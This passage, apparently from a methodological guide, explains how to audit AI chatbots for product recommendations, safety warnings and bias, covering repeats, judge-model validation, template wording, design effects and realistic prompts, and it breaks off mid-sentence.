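Auditors can't always request a dated version of a model. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models to recommend mental health treatments but could request a dated version of only five. For the others, they saved the model name returned with each answer and, where the provider supplied one, a code identifying the system's configuration.

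### Search, location and conversation history

If the assistant can search the web, its answer about the drain cleaner depends partly on the pages it finds that day, and the citations show only a few of them. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a search through ChatGPT's programming interface returned 37 pages on average, and the answer cited three. Gemini's programming interface lists only the sources associated with the answer, so auditors can't fully compare the two companies' searches. Neither list shows which page influenced the wording, but both are still worth saving because they can show whether the assistant found the product's label.

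The user's location matters because a brand may sell a different formula, with a different warning, in another country. The researchers sent all their requests through internet connections in the Netherlands and set the chatbot browsers to a Dutch time zone. OpenAI's programming interface let them specify Amsterdam as the user's approximate location, but Gemini's had no such setting. Because most of the questions were in English, the results don't represent what Dutch consumers see.

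The auditors asked each chatbot question in a new browser profile, without logging in. This prevents one answer from affecting the next, but it leaves out logged-in users, whose assistant may draw on earlier conversations. It also leaves out users who ask the question partway through a conversation, where their earlier messages could affect the answer.

The running order can also distort the results. Facchini ran the six pitches of the October round in a fixed sequence, so differences between their results could come from changes in the model during the run. The invented audit would have the same problem if its script finished one template before starting the next. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reshuffled their questions before each of the three rounds.

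### What repeats can average out

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so its answers to the same question vary. Repeating the question shows how much they vary. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same thing twice, about 18% of the products in the two answers appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's.

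How many repeats are enough depends on what the auditor wants to compare. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied this for audits that count the brands in an answer. The measure is reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well the average of several answers distinguishes one question from another:

$$G(n) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{question}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/n}$$

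Here σ²_question is how much the true averages differ between questions, σ²_repeat is how much answers to the same question vary, and n is the number of repeats. More repeats shrink only the second term in the denominator.

Reliability at five repeats was 0.96 for 250 different questions put to three models. It was 0.27 for five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, which differed in who would receive the gift. Answers varied about as much between repeats in both cases, with a σ²_repeat of 0.080 and 0.082. But σ²_question was 0.414 for the 250 questions and only 0.006 for the five versions, which all drew similar numbers of brands. Reliability was therefore higher for the 250 questions because they differed more from one another, not because their answers were more stable.

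The 0.27 is very uncertain. It comes from 50 answers by one model, Gemini, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.52. Żatuchin advises auditors to calculate the number of repeats from a small pilot. For a reliability of 0.80, the formula gives n = 4σ²_repeat/σ²_question, which is one repeat for the 250 questions. For the five gift questions it gives about 56, but there is too little data to settle on any number.

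The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of repeats for different kinds of study. Żatuchin later found that the results behind these numbers came from synthetic data, because the analysis code had loaded the real files and then overwritten them with the output of a data generator. A test for changes over time had used real files, but read a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer instead of the brands. The second version recalculates these results and withdraws the fixed numbers.

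Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in the method, as chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses it in a product. All five of the reanalysed datasets come from Żatuchin's earlier studies. The general approach has some independent support. A pilot correctly predicted the reliability of longer runs in 37 of 39 cases on three datasets that other teams had collected, though these covered political opinions and benchmark accuracy, not brands.

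In the invented audit, running each of the 4,000 prompts five times is plenty to average out the randomness in the overall rate, but the estimate for any single prompt is much less reliable. If the assistant omits the warning in 12% of its answers to the bleach question, there is a 53% chance (0.88⁵) that all five answers will include it. The auditor would need many more repeats to conclude that the prompt is safe or that one wording works better than another.

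Repeating a question doesn't remove every error. If the script uses the wrong access route, every repeat does too, and if the judge model doesn't classify a certain phrase as a warning, it will probably miss that phrase each time. Repeats run on the same afternoon also can't show that the provider will replace the model next month.

### Getting product names out of the answers

Before scoring, the auditor has to deal with answers that are empty or cut off. The judge model would flag these as failures because they contain no warning, even though a connection problem or length limit may be the cause. Flathers and colleagues accepted only complete answers. If an answer reached their limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), they reran the prompt with a limit of 10,000.

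Audits of recommendations must then turn the text into a list of products. The simplest way is to search for names from a dictionary, but this can produce many false matches. In one of the datasets that Żatuchin reanalysed, a program identified the accounting firm EY by searching for the letters "ey", which also occur in "they" and "money". It counted the firm in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. A corrected program, which looked for whole words and checked capitals and context, found it in 437.

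The gift data had similar problems. In the answers from the GPT and Grok models, the program found 117 brand names, of which 100 were "away" or "ember". Most of the matches were parts of longer words, such as "ember" in "remember". The reliability of 0.27 was calculated from Gemini counts that used the same matching rule, and nobody has checked those counts against human labels.

A program can also treat two names for the same thing as different. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products, so their figures for how often ChatGPT repeated itself are probably somewhat low. Flathers and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model copy out the treatments in each answer, then matching them to a dictionary of brand names, generic names and abbreviations.

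Even when a name is extracted correctly, the answer may not be recommending it. Flathers and colleagues had their judge model record whether each answer recommended a treatment, advised against it, did both or only mentioned it. In the invented audit, a search for the word "bleach" would pass an answer that suggests pouring in bleach afterwards.

### Scoring with a judge model

A judge model receives the question, the answer and written rules, and returns a verdict in a fixed format. In the invented audit, it also needs the warning from each product's label. The rules must cover borderline cases, such as an answer that warns against mixing the drain cleaner with "other cleaning products" but doesn't mention bleach. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as calling a product the best if it named the best option, but not if it said what the product was best used for.

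To check a judge model, people score a sample of answers by the same rules and compare their scores with the model's. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement with their judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was 0.78 for first-person preferences and 0.70 for calling a product the best. On the same 56 answers, it was only 0.08 for recognising an unranked list of products, a category they left out of their results. Because a judge model can be good at one task and useless at another, the auditor has to check each task separately.

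Smaller differences also require a more accurate judge. Errors by a judge with an alpha of 0.78 can't plausibly explain the gap between ChatGPT's 79% and Gemini's 7%, but they could explain why AI Overviews called a product the best slightly more often than Gemini did (48% against 43%).

Flathers and colleagues chose their judge by comparing four models on accuracy and cost. They refined its instructions on examples, tested them on 19 other answers and then stopped changing them. For the final check, two people independently coded each of 300 answers. The coders could see which treatments the judge had found, but not whether it had labeled them as recommended, so they couldn't copy its labels. The sample included extra answers in which the judge had found advice against a treatment, because a random sample might have contained too few.

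The invented audit needs a similar check for two kinds of error. Some of the 2,400 flagged answers may contain the warning in unusual words, and some of the other 17,600 may lack it. If the auditor knows how often each error occurs, they can adjust the 12% figure statistically.

Like the assistant, the judge model can change while keeping the same name. If the auditor repeats the audit next year and the rate falls to 9%, the assistant may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. To find out, the auditor can have the new judge score the old answers, but only if someone saved their full text.

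## How much the wording of a template decides the result

Changing one verb in a template can change an audit's result, even when the assistant, access route and judge model stay the same. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (October 2026), Parikh reports asking 102 language models four questions about brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers.

Three of the questions differed only in how they asked for a brand: "Name a running shoe brand", "Choose a running shoe brand" and "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?" Each ended with an instruction to reply with the name only. For the fourth, Parikh asked for a recommendation without that instruction, let the model answer, and then asked "Which one would you pick?" Each model answered the single-turn questions eight times per category and the two-turn question four times.

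For each category, Parikh then found the consensus brand, the one the models gave most often, and checked whether it differed from the consensus under "name".

| Question | Categories with a new consensus brand | Answers matching the brand that the same model usually names | Running shoe | Browser | Laptop | Search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 42 | 89% | Nike | Chrome | Dell | Google |
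| Choose | 6 of 42 | 73% | Nike | Firefox | Dell | Google |
| Recommend | 16 of 42 | 57% | Brooks | Firefox | Lenovo | Google |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 of 42 | 31% | Brooks | Firefox | Apple | DuckDuckGo |

Models give market leaders when a template asks them to name a brand, but mostly choose smaller brands with a specialist following when it asks them to recommend one. Two auditors who made no mistakes would therefore report that language models favour different brands, Nike if their templates said "name" and Brooks if they said "recommend".

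### Noise or a different question

If two wordings are meant to measure the same thing but give different results, the difference is measurement error, which the auditor can reduce by averaging over more wordings. Averaging doesn't help when the wordings measure different things, because both results can be correct and their average describes neither.

Going from "name" to "recommend" changed the consensus brand in 38% of categories, and Parikh's checks suggest this is mostly because the two are different questions. Chance doesn't explain the change, because when Parikh split the answers to the "name" question into two halves, the consensus brand was the same in both halves in every category. Rewording explains only a little of it. Two rewordings of the "recommend" question, tried on 14 of the models, changed the consensus in 5 and 3 of 39 categories, or roughly a tenth.

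The two questions also draw on different associations that models learn early in training. Parikh tested Tulu, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The copy from the first stage, which can only continue a text, continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20.

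Later training widened the gap. Parikh gave three open models a list containing both the usually named brand and the usually picked one. The picked brand's share rose by 11 to 24 percentage points during the stage that teaches a model which of two answers is better, although that stage's training data contained almost no brand comparisons. Parikh suspects the preference comes from the other language models that judged the answers, but hasn't established this.

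An instruction about the answer's format can matter almost as much as the verb. When Parikh removed "Reply with the name only", the consensus brand changed in 7% of categories for prompts using "name", 29% for "choose" and 31% for "recommend". Auditors like this instruction because one-word answers are easy to score, but few shoppers would type it.

Without the instruction, a model usually recommends several brands, and the result then depends on whether the auditor counts mentions or final picks. In the two-turn conversations, the brand that a model usually names appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations, but the model made it the final pick in only 31% of conversations.

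An auditor with such data may claim that models most often answer Brooks when asked to recommend a running shoe brand. The bigger claim that "AI prefers Brooks to Nike" needs a separate argument that a model's preference is the brand it recommends, not the one it names first. Some broader conclusions are safer. Nike and Brooks are both American, so a count of American brands like the one by Rienecker and colleagues would be the same whether the template asks models to name a brand or recommend one. The count would change for airlines, where the most common answer is Delta when models are asked to name one and Singapore Airlines when they are asked to recommend one.

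Parikh's questions are also very short and leave out the shopper's budget and feet. The models gave nearly all their answers without a web search, though this may matter less than it seems. In a spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available in all 42 categories but never used it, and it moved away from the named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models had.

### Small edits that should change nothing

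Researchers noticed the problem before chatbots became popular. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took templates from published tests for social bias and edited them by hand, keeping the essential content. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". A small group of specialists reviewed the edits.

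In a test of a program that labels sentences as positive or negative, 13 of 40 edited templates changed the verdict on whether it treated men and women differently. Results from a fill-in-the-blank test were even less stable. With the template "[target] is [attribute]", the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. Replacing "is" with "was" raised this to 67%, and "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. Across the study's four tasks, the effect of edits on measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. All four tasks used RoBERTa, a small model by current standards, so the effects may differ in size for today's assistants.

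In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) ran a similar test on eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They showed each model 200 statements expressing stereotypes and asked whether it agreed, using five nearly identical questions such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" Each model had to answer yes or no, with randomness set to zero. In 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs, the answer changed with the wording.

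Wording accounts for only part of that, because models sometimes change their answer even when the prompt stays the same. To measure this, the researchers compared three wordings with three identical calls on 320 of the combinations. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases across wordings (averaged over all possible sets of three) and in 6.3% across identical calls, so more than half of the instability would have appeared without any rewording. The difference is about four percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.5 if each combination is treated as a separate observation. If each of the eight models is treated as one observation instead, the interval includes zero, so the extra instability from rewording may not hold for models in general.

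Each model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings. The ranking of the models changed less. Under each of four wordings, at most one of the 28 pairs of models swapped places compared with the overall ranking, and under the fifth, four pairs did.

Rankings became less stable when the researchers changed the type of task as well as the words. They turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of test. In one, the model read about a situation and chose which of two people a description fitted. In another, it chose the more natural and plausible of two sentences. GPT-5.4 scored 6.75 points lower on bias than Llama-3 70B in the first and 24 points higher in the second. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once across the four tests. As with "name" and "recommend", these changes aren't just error, because judging a sentence to be natural doesn't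 imply agreeing with it.

### Spreading the same number of answers over more templates

Gan and colleagues also worked out how an auditor with a limited budget should spend it. They had already collected answers to all 200 statements under 360 templates. The templates were grouped into 18 conditions, each with its own task, role, viewpoint or tone, such as casting the model as a sociologist or using an indignant tone. The researchers sampled from the collected answers to simulate 10,000 audits for each of three designs, with 200 answers per model in each audit.

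| Design | Average error in a model's score | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| 200 combinations of template and statement, drawn at random | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| 200 answers spread evenly over the 18 conditions | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

Using many templates cut the error by more than 80% without requiring more answers. Random selection accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and making the spread deliberately even added little. Partial spreading reduced the error less, to 6.28 points with four conditions and 3.80 with nine.

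The errors in the table are distances from the average over the researchers' own 360 templates, with every condition counted equally. The researchers chose the conditions for breadth and didn't take them from chat logs, and they point out that this average isn't weighted by how people use the models. An error of 1.75 points therefore means that 200 well-spread answers can nearly reproduce the result of 72,000. If people rarely talk to assistants in the ways the 360 templates represent, the result from all 72,000 answers could still be far from the rate in real use.

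### Open and closed questions

The invented audit reports an absolute failure rate, which can change a lot with the form of the question. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises an audit for the journal BMJ Open that tested this on health questions. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to five chatbots. Closed questions often had one correct answer, while open questions typically asked for a list.

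Experts then rated each of the 250 answers. According to ScienceAlert, they found 32% of answers to open questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives consistent counts, with 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers coming from open questions.

The overall rate of 19.6% is about midway between the two rates because half the questions were open. The researchers also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have overstated how often problematic answers occur.

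A list of six treatments has six places for an error, while a closed answer may have only one, so the contrast doesn't show that an open question makes a chatbot less careful. In the invented audit, one-line answers could instead do worse, because they leave little room for a warning.

The 125 answers to open questions also came from only 25 questions, each put to five chatbots. If a few of those questions were especially leading, several chatbots probably failed on the same ones. In that case, the 125 answers contain less information than answers to 125 separate questions would. The invented audit has the same weakness more severely, because its 20,000 answers came from ten templates.

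### What 20,000 answers are worth

In the invented audit, the ten templates fail at 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26%, for an average of 12%. (The audit with one template at 84%, in the first section, was a separate illustration.)

If all 20,000 answers were independent, the textbook formula would give the 12% a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0023,$$

or 0.23 percentage points, and a 95% interval of 12 plus or minus 0.45 points. But the answers aren't independent. An answer from the first template almost never fails, and one from the last fails about a quarter of the time.

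To correct the formula, let n be the number of answers, m the number per template, σ² the variance of a single score, and r the correlation between the scores of two answers from the same template. Answers from different templates have a correlation of zero. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of answers, including each answer with itself, divided by n². Every answer contributes σ² when paired with itself and rσ² for each of the m − 1 other answers from its template. Therefore

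$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{n\left[\sigma^2 + (m-1)\,r\,\sigma^2\right]}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr].$$

The fraction σ²/n is the variance for independent answers. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that interview many people in a few places. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise estimate. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

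That paper also defines r as the share of the total variance that lies between the groups, here the templates. The ten failure rates have a variance of 84 in squared percentage points. A yes-or-no score that averages 12% has a total variance of 12 × 88 = 1,056. This gives

$$r \approx \frac{84}{1{,}056} \approx 0.08, \qquad 1 + 1{,}999 \times 0.08 \approx 160, \qquad \frac{20{,}000}{160} = 125.$$

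The audit's 20,000 answers are worth about as much as 125 independent ones.

The simplest way to calculate the interval is to treat the ten template rates as ten observations. Their standard deviation is 9.2 points, so the standard error of their average is 9.2/√10, or 2.9 points. Ten observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 12% plus or minus 6.6 points, or 5.4% to 18.6%.

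Even a correlation of 0.08 has a large effect, because the formula multiplies it by 1,999. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more when they ignore such grouping. In the invented audit, the factor is almost 13.

### Checking the formula on real results

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked these predictions on a set of school maths problems made from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded one model's score. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

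An analyst who treated the problems as independent would not have noticed any difference between the designs, because the usual interval was about equally wide in both. That interval contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% with ten. Qiu estimated r at 0.74 from a separate group of problems, then used it to predict how much the spread would grow. The simple formula underestimated the growth by 13% to 21%, largely because it did not account for how few templates there were to draw from. A version that did was accurate to within a few percent.

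The value of r depends heavily on the test. In a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that only about 3% of the variance was between projects. An auditor therefore can't reuse a value from someone else's audit and has to estimate r from a pilot or from earlier results on the same prompts.

Answers cluster by prompt as well as by template. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) used 120 prompts to ask four models to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers. With 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. On nine questions asked in both English and a local language, the models named an individual in 36.7% of answers to the English version and 15.6% of answers to the local-language version. The difference was no longer statistically significant once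 the analysis allowed for clustering (p = 0.074).

Wording doesn't always have much influence. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treated three common prompting strategies as a sample from a wider range, and the choice of strategy explained little of the variation compared with other sources. An auditor can find this out only by using several templates and reporting the result for each.

### More templates or more products

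The formula also shows that as the number of answers per template grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling equal to the number of templates divided by r. For ten templates the ceiling is 10/0.08 = 125. The invented audit has nearly reached it, so more answers per template would add little. The table compares this audit with four other designs, assuming that new templates vary as much as the first ten and ignoring, for now, differences between products.

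| Templates | Products | Answers | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | 125 | 12 ± 6.6 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 200,000 | 126 | 12 ± 6.6 |
| 20 | 200 | 20,000 | 250 | 12 ± 4.3 |
| 40 | 100 | 20,000 | 490 | 12 ± 3.0 |
| 100 | 40 | 20,000 | 1,190 | 12 ± 1.9 |

Testing ten times as many products would cost ten times as much and add the equivalent of only one answer to the effective sample size. Repeating each prompt more often wouldn't help either. Using twice as many templates and half as many products would double the effective sample size and cost no more to run.

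New templates only help this much if they are new questions. Four rewordings of each of the original ten questions would make 40 templates but only ten clusters, so the interval would be much closer to 6.6 points than to 3.0. Qiu ran into this with the maths problems, whose 250 templates came from only 100 original questions. The first split between pilot and main data was by template, so about 30 questions ended up in both.

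Products also form clusters, because the assistant may consistently give the warning for bleach and omit it for an obscure solvent. Suppose the failure rates of products vary as much as those of templates, with a variance of 84. The 400 products then add 84/400 = 0.21 to the variance of the average, compared with 84/10 = 8.4 from the 10 templates, so the interval hardly changes.

In the last row of the table, however, 40 products would add 2.1 and 100 templates only 0.84, and the interval would be about 3.5 points each way instead of 1.9. Under this assumption, it would be best to divide the 20,000 answers among about 63 templates and 63 products, which would give an interval of about 3.3 points each way. Similar products widen the interval further. If 30 of the 400 products are drain cleaners with nearly the same label, they count as far fewer than 30 products.

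### Choosing the interval that fits the claim

When each result belongs to both a template and a product, statisticians usually use a mixed model, a regression that treats the templates and products as samples from larger groups and estimates how much variation comes from each. Keller and colleagues recommend a version in the NIST report. According to NIST, they tried it on results from 22 leading language models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It requires more assumptions about the data than a simple average does, but it also provides ways to check some of them.

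An auditor can also use a mixed model to decide whether to add questions or repeats. In NIST's example, the language models averaged about 83% on two sets of problems, one about simple tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, they did well on some questions and badly on others, but their results on any one question were fairly consistent across repeats. On the fallacies, their results varied more across repeats and less between questions. More questions would therefore help most with the tables, while more repeats would be more useful for the fallacies.

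The right interval for the invented audit depends on whether the claim is about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. For a claim about only these ten templates and 400 products (benchmark accuracy), the interval of 0.45 points is slightly too wide, because its formula also treats differences between the prompts as random variation. For a claim about questions like these ten (generalized accuracy), the interval is 6.6 points. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two but wants them to state their choice.

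Using the narrow interval to support the broad claim resembles the fixed-effect fallacy, psychologists' term for treating a sample of test materials as if no others existed. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to studies that treat one answer as typical of a prompt. One test that Seshadri and colleagues examined is an extreme case. It used about two million sentences from a single template, so its results can't show how much another template would have changed them.

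Even the wider interval is approximate. It assumes that the ten templates are a random sample of the similar questions the auditor could have written, but the auditor chose them. Ten is also a small number of clusters. Intervals that Qiu calculated by resampling ten whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

Kaur (2026) adds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the effective sample size is a shortcut for calculating variance and shouldn't be used in formulas that need a count of independent trials. This matters most when an audit finds no failures. Clustering makes an audit more likely to find none even if the assistant does sometimes fail, because all the templates may happen to be easy.

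Kaur recommends reporting the unit of analysis with either r or the effective sample size, and uses a test of Claude 2, an older model, to show why. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn at least one harmful answer. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, but readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what a user experiences, because Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

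An auditor can often measure the difference between two versions of an assistant more precisely than either version's failure rate, as long as both receive the same templates. Suppose next year's version fails a quarter less often on every template, so that the average falls from 12% to 9%. The new interval would run from 4.1% to 13.9% and overlap heavily with the old one. But the auditor can subtract the two rates template by template. The ten differences average 3 points and vary much less than the rates, so the interval for the average difference is 3 plus or minus 1.6 points. This is good evidence that the new version is better on questions of this kind, even though its failure rate remains uncertain.

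## How template prompts differ from what people type

The interval of 6.6 points accounts for variation among the questions the auditor might have written, but not for how those questions differ from what people with a blocked sink type. The obvious remedy is to use questions that people have typed, many of which are in public chat logs.

### Questions from chat logs

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their 117 shopping questions from CONSUMERQ, a larger collection they built from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, two public logs of conversations with language models. A small language model searched the logs for requests for buying advice and flagged 3,432 messages. The researchers used 593 of these to settle their rules, then read the other 2,839 and confirmed that 2,528 were requests for buying advice, so the filter's precision was 89.0%.

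Nobody read the messages the model passed over, so its recall, the share of all requests for advice that it found, is unknown. The researchers had told the model to favour precision, so it probably missed indirect requests, such as a complaint about an old laptop that only hints at wanting a new one. People who use these logged services also tend to be interested in technology and don't represent the general public. For these reasons the researchers use CONSUMERQ as a source of real wording, and not to estimate how often people ask for advice. They cut the 2,528 questions to 117 by keeping only those about physical products and dropping any that were very specific or mentioned a place, which removed some of the variety.

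Questions from real users reflect real use, but the auditor can't choose what they are about. The invented audit has 4,000 combinations of product and template. Even if every question in CONSUMERQ fit a different combination, 1,472 combinations would have no question. In practice, many questions would be about the same products, such as phones and laptops, and few would be about drain cleaner.

Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, searched chat logs and found 1,313 real prompts on six political topics. Sorting them by topic, by what the user wanted and by which side the user took gave 54 groups, only seven of which had more than 50 prompts. Only four prompts concerned the conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, because the logs predate it. OpenAI found that old WildChat conversations still indicate roughly how common different failures are in current use, but old logs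 can't supply prompts about events that hadn't happened or products that weren't on sale when they were collected.

### Real, templated and synthetic prompts side by side

Chalkidis wanted to know which kind of constructed prompt is the better substitute for what people type. The study extends IssueBench, the set of political writing requests built from chat logs, to include requests for information and for opinions. The topics are immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI, and the conflicts in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Each topic and task has neutral prompts and prompts that favour either side.

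For the templated set, Chalkidis used 50 templates per task and wrote slot text for each topic and stance, which gave 6 × 3 × 50 × 3 = 2,700 prompts. Finding templates for the two new tasks was very hard because most real prompts don't separate neatly into a reusable frame and a removable topic. For the synthetic set, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote another 2,700 prompts from detailed instructions and 20 real examples per topic. The instructions were to convey a user's side partly through the question's assumptions, not only through loaded words.

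Three people and three language models then each judged 120 groups of three prompts. Each group had one real, one templated and one synthetic prompt with the same topic, task and stance. The judges ranked the prompts in each group by how likely a real person was to have typed them, with 1 as the most likely and ties allowed.

| Prompts | Mean rank, people | Ranked first, people | Mean rank, models | Ranked first, models |
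|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.25 | 39.2% | 1.71 | 39.5% |
| Synthetic | 1.26 | 36.1% | 1.56 | 45.0% |
| Templated | 1.53 | 24.7% | 2.26 | 15.5% |

People found the synthetic prompts about as realistic as the real ones and the templated prompts less realistic. The models made a sharper distinction, ranking templated prompts first 29.5 percentage points less often than the best group, compared with 14.5 points for people. The mean ranks of people and models aren't comparable because ties pull the mean towards 1, and people gave ties in 83% of their rankings while models did so in 24%.

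The closeness of 1.25 and 1.26 is weaker evidence than it looks. All three people worked on AI-related subjects, they agreed with each other only slightly (0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.65 for the models), and they tied all three prompts in 37% of their rankings. The finding about templates is stronger because it emerged despite two features of the study that made it less likely. Chalkidis had written 20 versions of each slot text and rotated them to make the templates less obvious, and one of the three people recognised the slot text but chose not to count it against the prompts.

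A second test checked whether readers could tell what each prompt was meant to express. Two people labelled 150 prompts, and Chalkidis compared their labels with the intended ones using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the user's stance, kappa was 0.97 for synthetic prompts, 0.84 for real ones and 0.69 for templated ones. Templated prompts did better on topic, with a perfect score, because the text inserted into the template names the topic. Some synthetic prompts mentioned "the war" without saying which one, so Chalkidis had Claude fix these before the next experiment.

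### How slot text can create a leaning

Chalkidis sent both sets of 2,700 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3. Three other language models scored each answer from −2 (presents only one side) to +2 (presents only the other), with 0 for balanced or non-committal answers. Chalkidis used the majority verdict.

The table gives GPT-5.4 mini's average scores for neutral prompts, with templated prompts first in each cell and synthetic prompts second.

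| Topic | Information | Opinion | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (minus: urgent action) | −1.63 / −0.39 | −1.03 / −0.30 | −1.56 / −0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine (plus: pro-Ukraine) | 0.79 / 0.06 | 1.16 / 0.26 | 1.36 / 0.02 |
| Immigration (minus: more open) | 0.00 / −0.02 | −0.09 / −0.02 | −0.46 / 0.00 |
| Israel–Palestine (plus: pro-Palestine) | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.00 |
| US/Israel–Iran (plus: pro-Iran) | −0.06 / 0.00 | −0.06 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 |

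On the sixth topic, AI adoption, the two sets differed by at most 0.08. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task, answers to neutral templated prompts were on average 0.48 points from neutral, compared with 0.07 for synthetic prompts. Grok 4.3 showed the same pattern, with 0.36 and 0.05. An auditor using the templates would report that GPT-5.4 mini leans heavily towards urgent climate action even when the question is neutral, but would report only a slight leaning using the synthetic prompts.

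Chalkidis attributes most of the gap to the slot text, which has to name the topic and fit the grammar of every template. The neutral text for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". That wording suggests the problem is serious enough to need a response, and a model that accepts the suggestion is scored as leaning. The text for Ukraine was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which a model may read as criticism of Russia. These were the mildest versions available. Chalkidis had discarded a climate change version that began with "the severity of", which drew even more one-sided answers. That comparison is the best evidence for the explanation, because those words were the only difference.

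The slot text could also defeat the purpose of a prompt. To express the pro-Russian side, Chalkidis added "being justified" to the text about Ukraine. GPT-5.4 mini's answers to these prompts leaned towards Ukraine, by 0.96 points when the user asked for information and 1.27 when they asked for an opinion. Synthetic prompts written for the same side drew much more balanced answers (0.10 and 0.32). Across all the one-sided prompts, answers to the two sets differed by 0.41 points on average, but in no consistent direction.

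Some of the gap probably comes from how broad the questions are, rather than from leading slot text. A model can answer one of the neutral synthetic prompts, "What was the Kyoto Protocol?", without discussing how serious climate change is. That subject is harder to avoid when the model answers a template about climate change and climate policy in general.

The study doesn't show which set of prompts produces answers closer to those users receive. Chalkidis didn't collect answers to the real prompts because most groups had too few of them, so the argument for synthetic prompts depends on the realism ranking. The study also doesn't show that recognising a template changes a model's answer. Different models ranked and answered the prompts, and nobody tested whether the ones that answered, GPT-5.4 mini and Grok, recognised the templates.

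All of this concerns politics, and product names are easier to insert into a template because a name like "drain cleaner" is neutral. In a product audit, the leading words are more likely to be in the wording around the name. "Is [product] safe for children?" raises the subject of safety, which may prompt the assistant to give a warning it would otherwise have left out. Somebody who types "sink blocked again what do i pour down it" doesn't mention safety. If most of the ten templates mention it, the 12% is probably lower than the failure rate for questions that don't. The auditor can check by writing a second version of each template without the safety words and comparing the two rates.

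### Short tests and realistic tasks

The task in a prompt can also be artificial. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) call some common tests of social bias "trick tests" because their scenarios are contrived and lack context. They examined whether one such test predicts bias in texts that people might really ask for.

The short test gives a model the name of an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is". It then adds up the probabilities that the next word is male, such as "he", or female, such as "she". The researchers used 40 occupations, half with mostly female workers and half with mostly male workers. They compared the results with three longer tasks, in which the model wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of an imaginary software user, or a simple paragraph for somebody learning English. Each model wrote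 at least 30 texts per occupation for each task, and the researchers counted how many were about men and how many about women.

They used three measures of bias. For occupation o, let p_o^m and p_o^f be the probabilities of a male and a female result, and let O be the number of occupations. Then

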